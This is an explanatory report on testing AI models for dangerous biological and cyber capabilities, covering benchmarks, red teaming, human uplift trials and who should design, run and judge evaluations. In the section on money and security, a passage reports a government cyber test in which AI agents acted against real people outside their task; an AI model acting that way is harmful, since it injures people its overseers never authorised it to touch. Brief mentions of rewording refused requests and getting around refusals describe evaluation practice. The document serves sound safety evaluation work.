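# Who should test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and how to budget human-subject studies

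## How AI models are tested for dangerous capabilities, and by whom

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Much of this testing checks whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it could break into computer systems or help a person do so. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They run these tests before they release a new model. Private organisations and government institutes test some of the same models.

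Test results matter because the companies have made promises that depend on them. All the frontier developers have adopted the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which call on them to state in advance which risks they would treat as intolerable. A developer usually names a capability and promises stronger safeguards, or a delay, once a model has it. Laws in California and New York also require public reporting of safety evaluations. A test result can therefore delay a product or limit who may use it.

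### From question sets to human trials

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help an amateur break into a small hospital's computer network. The developer could test this in several ways, and the more realistic tests cost more.

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that the tester scores automatically or against an answer key. For example, a developer might give the model 300 questions on network security, and perhaps some practice break-ins, in which the model works by itself with software tools and has to find a piece of text on a target machine. The model might get 85% of the questions right, where security professionals average 60%. The developer can repeat the test on the next model for little more than the price of the computing. The run takes an afternoon, but checking and writing up the results take longer. The UK AI Security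 Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute took its present name in February 2025, allows one to two weeks for automated tests from start to finish.

The developer could also hire two penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, and give them a week with the model. The industry calls this expert probing red teaming. The testers pose as amateurs, ask for help at every stage, reword requests the model refuses, and note where its advice would have misled a beginner. They may find that the model plans well but fails at the first unexpected error, which no answer key would have revealed. Expert time is expensive, though, so the AI Security Institute usually tried each scenario only once. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, also point out that red-team reports rarely measure what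 a motivated person could manage with ordinary web search. Without that comparison, the testers can't tell how much further the model would get an amateur than the internet would, even if they found it helpful.

For that the developer needs a human uplift study, an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. The most reliable kind is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns participants by chance to a group with the tool or to a comparison group without it. So the developer builds a replica of the hospital's network and recruits 120 people with no security training. Sixty of them get the model and the internet, and the other sixty get the internet alone. Two weeks later 18 people in the first group have reached the mock patient records, against 6 in the second. Since chance did the sorting, the groups should have been about equally able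 at the start, and the model is the likeliest reason for the gap. (Whether 120 people are enough to tell such a gap from luck is a question of statistical power.)

The developer could report this result as a difference, 30% minus 10%, or 20 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio:

U = (success rate with the model) / (success rate without it) = 30% / 10% = 3

The ratio makes different tasks easier to compare, but it would also be 3 if the rates were 3% and 1%. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small study, one lucky participant could make U infinite, so it makes sense to report both figures. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a third condition, in which the model attempts the task with no person involved. This is important now that models carry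 out long tasks by themselves, because if the model gets into the replica network unaided, the amateur's skill makes little difference.

The meaning of an uplift result depends heavily on the comparison group. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and found that some studies allow the comparison group basic internet search while others give it human experts or other software. Participants may also cheat, because anyone in an internet-only group can open a chatbot in another tab, whereas a patient in a drug trial can't easily get the drug. The word "uplift" also has more than one meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, measured without human participants.

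### What a benchmark score can and cannot show

For a while, benchmarks were a cheap and useful way to test for dangerous capabilities. If a model answered virology questions worse than virologists did, it seemed unlikely that it could guide a novice through the work, so a developer could cite the low score as a reason not to worry.

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks. One was the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The best score on it more than quadrupled between models released in late 2022 and those released in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. The questions are hard even for the experts, who scored 21.1% according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But the same report describes the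 test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability."

A model can't pass on knowledge it lacks, but one that has the knowledge may still fail to turn a novice into a competent technician, because the novice must ask the right question, notice when an answer is wrong and then do the work by hand. An essay from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, draws this lesson from a 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices, in which access to AI did not significantly affect whether they completed all the core tasks. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading evaluations as a scientist reads a paper, asking what the experimenters measured and which claims that supports. The invented 85% measures answers to questions, so it supports a claim about the model's knowledge of network security but is very weak evidence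 of what the amateur could do with the model's help.

Low scores can also mislead. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because better tools or prompts may bring out more. In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security benchmark. After other researchers built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Low scores are still useful. For misuse by people, as Barnett and Thiergart accept, testers need only be better than the likely attackers at getting results out of the model. That is plausible if the attackers are amateurs, but much less so if they work for a hostile state.

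### Developers, outside evaluators and governments

Developers know their models best and can test them at any point in training, but they also earn money by releasing the models they test.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a model but is neither its developer nor a government agency. Examples are METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. These evaluators have no product to sell, but they need the developer's permission to access an unreleased model, and often the developer pays them too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another, and the ratings stopped reflecting the risk. Refusing payment solves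 only part of the problem, because the developer can still withhold access next time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many of the available experts also hold equity in frontier AI companies.

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), third-party evaluators have mostly worked through external interfaces, sending a model queries and reading its replies shortly before release. The heads of frontier companies have recently committed to letting some evaluators work inside the companies, with access closer to an employee's.

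Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, don't depend on developers for their income and can draw on secret information about who might misuse a model. But where no law compels developers to give them access, they too rely on developers' goodwill. The British institute has described its role as both verifying companies' claims and acting as a "constructive partner" to them. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that an organisation should not audit a developer it has provided services to. Giving free technical advice creates a similar conflict of interest, though a weaker one than selling a service. Institutes may also have a conflict of interest if their government wants its own AI industry to win.

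### Designing, running, setting the threshold, deciding

Arguments about who should test AI models often treat four jobs as one: designing the test, running it, setting the threshold (the result that counts as dangerous), and deciding what happens when a model crosses it. In the hospital example, a university could design the replica network and the scoring rules, a contractor could run the trial, a standards body could set the threshold at a 20-point gain, and a regulator could decide whether the developer may release the model.

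Today the developer often does most of these jobs. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies largely control what is tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted.

Some tests are already designed by one organization and run by another. Philanthropic funders paid for a benchmark of biological skills that major AI firms now use before release, according to *ABC-Bench* (2026). The OpenAI document that accompanied GPT-6.2, excerpted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes tests OpenAI designed and one from an outside firm, Sequitur Research. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators who designed tests without controlling the computing, funding and model access were at most partially independent in the cases studied. They describe a 2025 joint exercise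 by government institutes in which Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model.

Companies mostly set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the thresholds for cyber attacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and found little agreement. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would result, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold in the February 2026 version of its policy, although it continued to test.

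Anterola and colleagues would put such thresholds into a common unit, expected harm, which for each route of attack is

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose amateurs attempt 1,000 attacks on small hospitals a year, and each success does $200,000 of damage. At the comparison group's 10% success rate, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If the model raises that rate to 30%, the expected harm is $60 million, so the model adds $40 million. If the developer cuts exposure to a tenth by selling access only to vetted customers, the model adds $4 million. Every input is uncertain. Success rates measured on a replica may not hold for a real hospital, and easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support any numerical estimate.

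Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle whether $4 million a year is acceptable. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues want a similar separation for AI, in which evaluators provide "evidence, not verdicts" to regulators, courts and insurers. This would also spare evaluators from having to certify a model as safe using methods that the AI Security Institute considered too immature for that purpose.

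### Money, security and participants' time

Even if human trials give the best evidence, requiring one before every release would be very hard because there is so little time for testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one recent model. SecureBio received access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and a final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. In those 22 days, SecureBio found a weakness in the safeguards and OpenAI fixed it, but there would not have been time to recruit and train a hundred volunteers and watch them work for several weeks.

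Participants are scarce. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and nobody can recruit real attackers, so researchers use students or professionals instead. Each new model requires new participants, whereas a benchmark can be rerun. The developer may also update the model during a study, so that early and late participants use different versions.

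For a large company, money is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. According to METR's essay, the trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of what leading biology benchmarks cost to build, and skilled staff are a tighter constraint than money. Four people worked on the trial full-time for over a year. A few such trials a year would still be a serious expense for an evaluator that relies on grants, which is one reason it matters who pays.

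Security concerns limit which tasks researchers can use and what they can publish. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks and have to argue that these resemble the real ones. Of the 16 studies covered in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, three were unlikely ever to be made public, for security or commercial reasons. Testing can also cause harm. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AI agents acted against real people outside their task. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened its controls.

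One way around these problems is to run cheap tests on every model and expensive ones only when the cheap tests show cause for concern, as in the AI Security Institute's early tiers. But models now outscore experts on so many benchmarks that almost every model would trigger the expensive tests. METR's essay suggests running human trials on a fixed schedule instead, perhaps twice a year, and using benchmarks to cover the models released in between. Some models would then be on the market for months before anyone measured their effect on people. That may be tolerable when the developer can still tighten the safeguards after release, but a developer can't take back model weights it has published for anyone to download.

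## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

Luca Righetti, who wrote the METR essay proposing two human trials a year, had just helped to run the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices and is one of its senior authors. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June 26 to August 22, 2025, under its earlier name, Panoplia Laboratories. The trial tested whether people with almost no laboratory experience would get further in hands-on biology with AI models and the internet than with the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but Active Site kept them separate and used only low-risk materials.

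### How the trial worked

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited around Boston through universities, social media and recruitment sites. They sought adults with no more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five recruits were undergraduates and half were in a biological field, so they were beginners at laboratory work but not representative of the public. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

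An independent statistician randomly assigned them to an AI group of 77 and an internet group of 76, balancing the morning and afternoon shifts so there would be enough bench space. The team had fixed beforehand when the random numbers would be taken from a public source run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so nobody could keep redrawing the groups until they liked the result.

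The internet group could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. Active Site blocked email, messaging and every AI tool it knew of, including AI summaries in search results. The AI group could use the same resources as the internet group, plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on August 7, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The companies' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biology questions, were turned off. Before being assigned to groups, all participants took a four-hour course in using AI models.

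Participants then had 39 sessions of four hours each, or 156 hours over eight weeks. They started with a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. A final task involved measuring genetic material. Active Site told participants what to achieve, but they had to find a method themselves and pick the materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

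For each task, the team set a measurable standard for success and a lower one for partial success. The investigators, the data analysts and the staff who measured the samples didn't know which group had produced them. This investigator blinding prevents a hopeful researcher from passing a borderline sample because it came from the AI group. Two couriers with no part in the judging collected the samples under code numbers, and staff assessed the two groups' work in mixed batches. The participants knew whether they had AI.

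Active Site also preregistered the trial, filing its hypothesis and main outcome before participants started, so that it couldn't search the results afterwards for the most striking comparison. The team did change some details later, such as lowering the pass mark for virus production after the sessions had ended, to match what its own staff could achieve. But it made that change before learning who had been in which group, so it could not have chosen the new mark to favour either one.

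### What happened

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). If AI made no difference, at least four of those nine people would be in the AI group about 76% of the time by chance (the reported P = 0.759). That is far above the 5% cutoff researchers usually use to call a difference significant.

The success rates for the separate tasks, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, look better for AI:

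| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Growing cells came closest to a significant difference (P = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 80% against 63%, and significant (P = 0.025). This second result is weak evidence, because excluding people after random assignment can unbalance the groups, and testing several tasks makes it more likely that at least one difference will be significant by chance.

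Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group did better on 21 of them, but the steps are not independent, because a person who never starts a task fails every step in it. A more informative statistical model, based on how far each participant got, gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

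Another model pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team turned to pooling because few people had finished, so this estimate is exploratory and carries less weight than the preregistered comparison. None of these analyses shows any sign of a large effect, and the most likely reading is that AI helped modestly.

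### What the result rules out

Most forecasters had expected more novices to finish the core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking is uncertain.

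The trial is strong evidence against a gain as large as the median forecast of 15 percentage points. By a standard method for comparing two percentages, four successes in 77 and five in 76 are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. It is therefore very unlikely that mid-2025 models greatly increase the share of novices who could do this work in eight weeks.

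It is still quite possible that AI doubles a low success rate. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts imply a ratio of 27/12, or 2.25, which is inside that range. So the forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish with AI, but the trial can't show that they were wrong about the relative effect. The virologists' forecasts imply a ratio of only 1.33, close to the pooled estimate, so the virologists mainly overrated what beginners could do without help.

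The uncertainty is this wide because only nine people finished. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead, six to five. The team had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rates it observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The percentages are also not estimates of how often a real attacker would succeed. Active Site made things easier by supplying an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplifying some of the work, and never asking anyone to join the tasks into one project. But the trial kept participants from working longer than eight weeks, studying at night, or asking other people for advice, all of which a real attacker could do.

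The forecasters found the result mildly reassuring. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. If a later trial instead found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

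### Bad users or bad advice?

A common objection is that the participants used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though models can often diagnose a problem more easily from a photograph than from a beginner's description. Some participants hardly used the models. METR acknowledges in its essay that the trial understates the danger if a determined attacker would learn to use the models properly.

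Hong and colleagues looked for signs of this. Participants averaged 23 prompts a day, so most were trying. Those who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only core task with enough successes for such a comparison. The comparison could miss a real benefit, because people who are stuck tend to ask more questions. But the participants' opinions were consistent with this result. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to see it as somewhat less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

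The chat records suggest that much of the fault lay with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed these records and the participants' notebooks for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They concentrated on the DNA task, which began with choosing materials and a method, a step that could be done on a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed because they lacked hands-on experience.

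But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. The people who got the plan right were probably more capable than average, so the others might not have done as well with the same plan. Even so, bad advice seems to have been a serious obstacle, and one that newer models can fix.

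This strengthens another complaint, that the result was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. According to METR's essay, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and cope much better with badly written questions. The researchers expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. An online study cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) provides some support for this, though it involved no laboratory work. AI made novices in that study about four times as accurate.

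Active Site presents the trial as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later trials, which seems right. Experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do with the internet alone. The trial measured this, and that measurement should stay useful for longer than any result about a particular model. But the trial isn't evidence that a model released in late 2026 gives novices little help.

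### Novices or experts?

Some critics think that Active Site studied the wrong people. Novices may be the last to benefit from a better model, because they can't ask precise questions or recognise a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners. If so, a developer that waits for a novice trial to show a large effect will get its warning only after the model has been helping trained people for some time.

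Two past cases partly support the critics. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had people with graduate degrees working on them. The FBI concluded that a US government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

The main reason to study novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one adult in ten million would try to start an epidemic. That makes 25 people among the 250 million Americans without advanced training in biology, and 0.02 among the 200,000 with doctorates in the subject. A specialist would have to be more than a thousand times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same risk. Specialists may well have that large an advantage at present, since an untrained person's chance of completing the whole project may be close to zero. But because there are so many novices, a model that raised their chances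 even slightly could add more risk than one that helped experts a lot.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, give another argument for focusing on beginners. They argue that people who call laboratory experience a barrier lump together expert judgement, which takes years to acquire, and basic manual techniques, which a beginner can learn in weeks, even without supervision. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the team had expected to be hard, but far fewer managed to assemble DNA or produce the virus, even after eight weeks of practice.

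Studies can also recruit recent graduates, who fall between undergraduates and professors in experience. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate of 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022. Recent graduates are numerous and know enough to catch some of a model's mistakes, so both sides of the argument have reasons to study them. The 2025 trial provides little evidence about them. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed AI's effect on the cell-growing task, but nearly all their participants had very little experience.

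Trials with experts would be harder to run. According to METR's essay, expert teams are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and research with dangerous applications needs closer oversight. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do, so a small trial could easily end up with the stronger people in one group. Researchers could instead compare each expert's performance with and without AI, by having them do two similar tasks, one under each condition, in random order.

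### How independent was it?

Active Site, which sells no AI model, designed and ran the trial, but the trial was not independent of AI companies in its funding or its access to models. It was funded by the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Sentinel Bio (a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention) and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies whose models the participants used. Hong and colleagues thank staff at those companies, and at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, for help with the study's design and operations. Using the models without their safety classifiers presumably also required the companies' cooperation. They declare no competing interests in the paper.

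The funders also had a say in publication. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and determine whether and when to release them. Hong and colleagues disclose that the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member board. There is a good reason to check a study like this for dangerous details before publication, but the arrangement meant that the industry with the most to lose from an alarming result helped decide whether the public would see it.

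There is little reason to think this distorted the findings. The funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it. The team chose the main outcome in advance and expected the AI group to succeed about twice as often, so it is very unlikely to have picked the tasks to make AI look harmless. Blinding helped protect the measurements from bias, and the analysis code is public. SecureBio and RAND were also able to examine the chat records and publish a less reassuring interpretation, although both had helped with the original study.

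The companies control access and part of the funding. That control threatens future trials more than this one, and preregistration does not protect against it.

### The 2026 trial

Active Site has already started another laboratory study. Its leaders expect to have data from "a new 2026 novice uplift study", including chat logs and notebook entries, according to MATS's *Active Site*, a notice recruiting fellows for a research mentoring programme. They say they are only considering work with experts.

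The organisation's job advertisements give some details, although they don't name the study. Active Site offered people with minimal biology experience $26.25 an hour, plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400, to teach themselves laboratory techniques as a *Research Protocol Technician*. The post ran for eight weeks from June 26, 2026, at four hours a day, much like the 2025 trial. Active Site also advertised for a *Humanities Research Fellow* on the same terms and dates, so the new participants may know less biology than those in 2025, which would complicate any comparison between the two trials. It then advertised the technician post again for September 24 to November 20, apparently for a second round. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have published any results.

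After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that if the trial were repeated in 2026, a median of 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% by 2030. They predicted this before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the novices' trouble came from bad advice.

Active Site also hopes to get more out of each trial. It suggests that MATS fellows could use the records of real participants to build a computer simulation of the laboratory, in which a person or an AI model would choose a step and see what happened to participants who had done something similar. If its predictions matched the results of later trials, developers could use it to test every new model within days. The simulation would need regular checking because people may work differently with much better models than they did with those from 2025 and 2026.

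## Human trials run by the companies themselves

Active Site published its results six months after its participants left the laboratory. A company that wants a human trial to inform a release decision can't wait that long. Companies' own trials have therefore been shorter, and most have tested what people can write, such as a plan or a set of instructions, rather than what they can do in a laboratory.

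### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course, whom it called students. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. GPT-4 was already on the market, so no release depended on the result.

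Participants worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. They had up to five hours, and the median participant took about three. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and a scoring guide for each. One of its experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, a second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI checked them again with an AI model. An answer that missed an early step earned no accuracy points for later ones.

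Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. The two gains are hard to compare because OpenAI gave only the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift", and neither gain was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI had measured so many things. Five measures on five tasks make 25 comparisons, and the standard correction for that many would lower the significance cutoff from 5% to 0.2%. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. It also points out that these corrections are meant to prevent false alarms, while missing a real danger could be far worse in a test for dangerous capabilities.

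The study was expensive, mostly because of security and the number of hours OpenAI had to pay for. The experts worked at a guarded site without their phones, and everyone had to pass a criminal background check. Every repetition would also teach another group of people something about biological weapons, which gave OpenAI a reason besides cost to keep the study small.

### Anthropic's 2025 trial and the release of Claude Opus 4

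In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic procedures, some with its model Claude and some with only the internet (*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025). Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. If people can already do a task without help, a model can't improve their results much, so the trial provided almost no evidence either way. Anthropic then helped fund Active Site's larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

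Anthropic's trials of written plans had more influence on its decisions. It described one in May 2025, in the system card (the report a company publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic found the participants through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

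On average, the internet-only group scored 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated the ratio of each model group's score to the internet-only group's score as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

Opus 4 was therefore below the lower threshold. But Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold and released it with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, which include filters that block a narrow range of dangerous answers. Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary safeguards.

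The trial was only part of the evidence. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned Opus 4 for three days, thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages. Opus 4 also exceeded Anthropic's threshold for concern on one automated virology task. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, and every plan in the human trial contained at least one critical failure.

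The upper threshold of 5 was impossible to reach. With the internet-only group at 25%, perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible gain was 75. So the trial could have reassured Anthropic, but it probably couldn't have shown the level of risk that Anthropic considered serious.

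Opus 4 was also one of the models in Active Site's trial, where AI made little difference to how many novices finished the laboratory work. Both results could be right, because a much better plan may still contain a mistake that makes it fail, or require skills its author lacks. Anthropic acknowledges that written trials are much weaker evidence about the real world, but it had to decide about Opus 4 nine months before Hong and colleagues published the laboratory results.

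### How one participant can change the ratio

With so few people, one participant can change the ratio a lot. The table below assumes eight people in each group and keeps the average score with Opus 4 at 63%. It shows what the ratio would have been if one or two average members of the internet-only group had done much worse or much better.

| Change in the internet-only group | Group average | Ratio |
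|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.5 |
| One person scores 0% instead of 25% | 21.9% | 2.9 |
| Two people score 0% instead of 25% | 18.8% | 3.4 |
| One person scores 50% instead of 25% | 28.1% | 2.2 |
| Two people score 50% instead of 25% | 31.3% | 2.0 |

Individual scores in the internet-only group affect the ratio most, because the ratio divides by that group's average, which is the smaller number. If one participant in that group had given up, Opus 4's ratio would have passed the threshold of 2.8. Two unusually good participants in the group would have brought it down to not far above Sonnet 4's. A 25-point improvement by one internet-only participant would have lowered the ratio to 2.2, about as much as if someone using Opus 4 had scored 0% instead of 63%.

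Anthropic reports the averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% without defining the margin. If it is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores varied, the 95% range for Opus 4's ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.7. The same calculation gives about 1.1 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4, which is entirely below 2.8. On this reading, Anthropic was right to treat the two models differently, and even a very small trial was of some use. But if the margin is the uncertainty in the average itself, Opus 4's range includes both no effect and a ratio of 5.

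These ranges also assume that the groups were equally able to begin with. Anthropic calls the trial "controlled" but doesn't say whether it assigned people at random. It also doesn't say whether Deloitte's graders knew which plans came from people with Claude.

### Trials with experts in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was already treating its best models as able to help people with basic technical training, so it turned to testing whether they could help experts. In April it published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the general public. Anthropic had asked PhD biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence to each write complete instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure in 16 hours. Graders checked the instructions for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

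The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Nobody wrote instructions that would have worked, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

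The results for the older models show how hard it is to track progress with groups this small. In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the group using its successor, Opus 4.6. The newer model may have given worse help, but the Opus 4.5 group also had four days to use their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. Ordinary differences between people could also explain the gap.

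Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times by itself, and it averaged 4.0 failures. So the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone, at least on this written task. If that holds for other written tasks, a company could learn much of what it needs from automated runs and reserve human participants for hands-on work.

Even these short trials took too long to run on the finished model, so the biologists worked with an earlier version. Anthropic used automated tests to argue that the released version had comparable abilities.

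In June 2026 Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 is for approved users, and Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone. Anthropic had tested the model with several groups of people. In one trial, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" but no scores, and a comparison group of three is too small to show much.

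The result that worried Anthropic most came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop against an engineered disease. Six biologists each spent 16 hours working with an expert in using AI. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, yet two of the other three pairs beat all of them. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

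Anthropic may be right that the model nullified the specialists' advantage, but the exercise is weak evidence for it. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places out of six about 20% of the time, so the result fits Anthropic's conclusion. But with only six pairs, the generalists could also have come out ahead by luck even if specialists still had a modest advantage. No pair worked without the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it, and the time saved is only an estimate.

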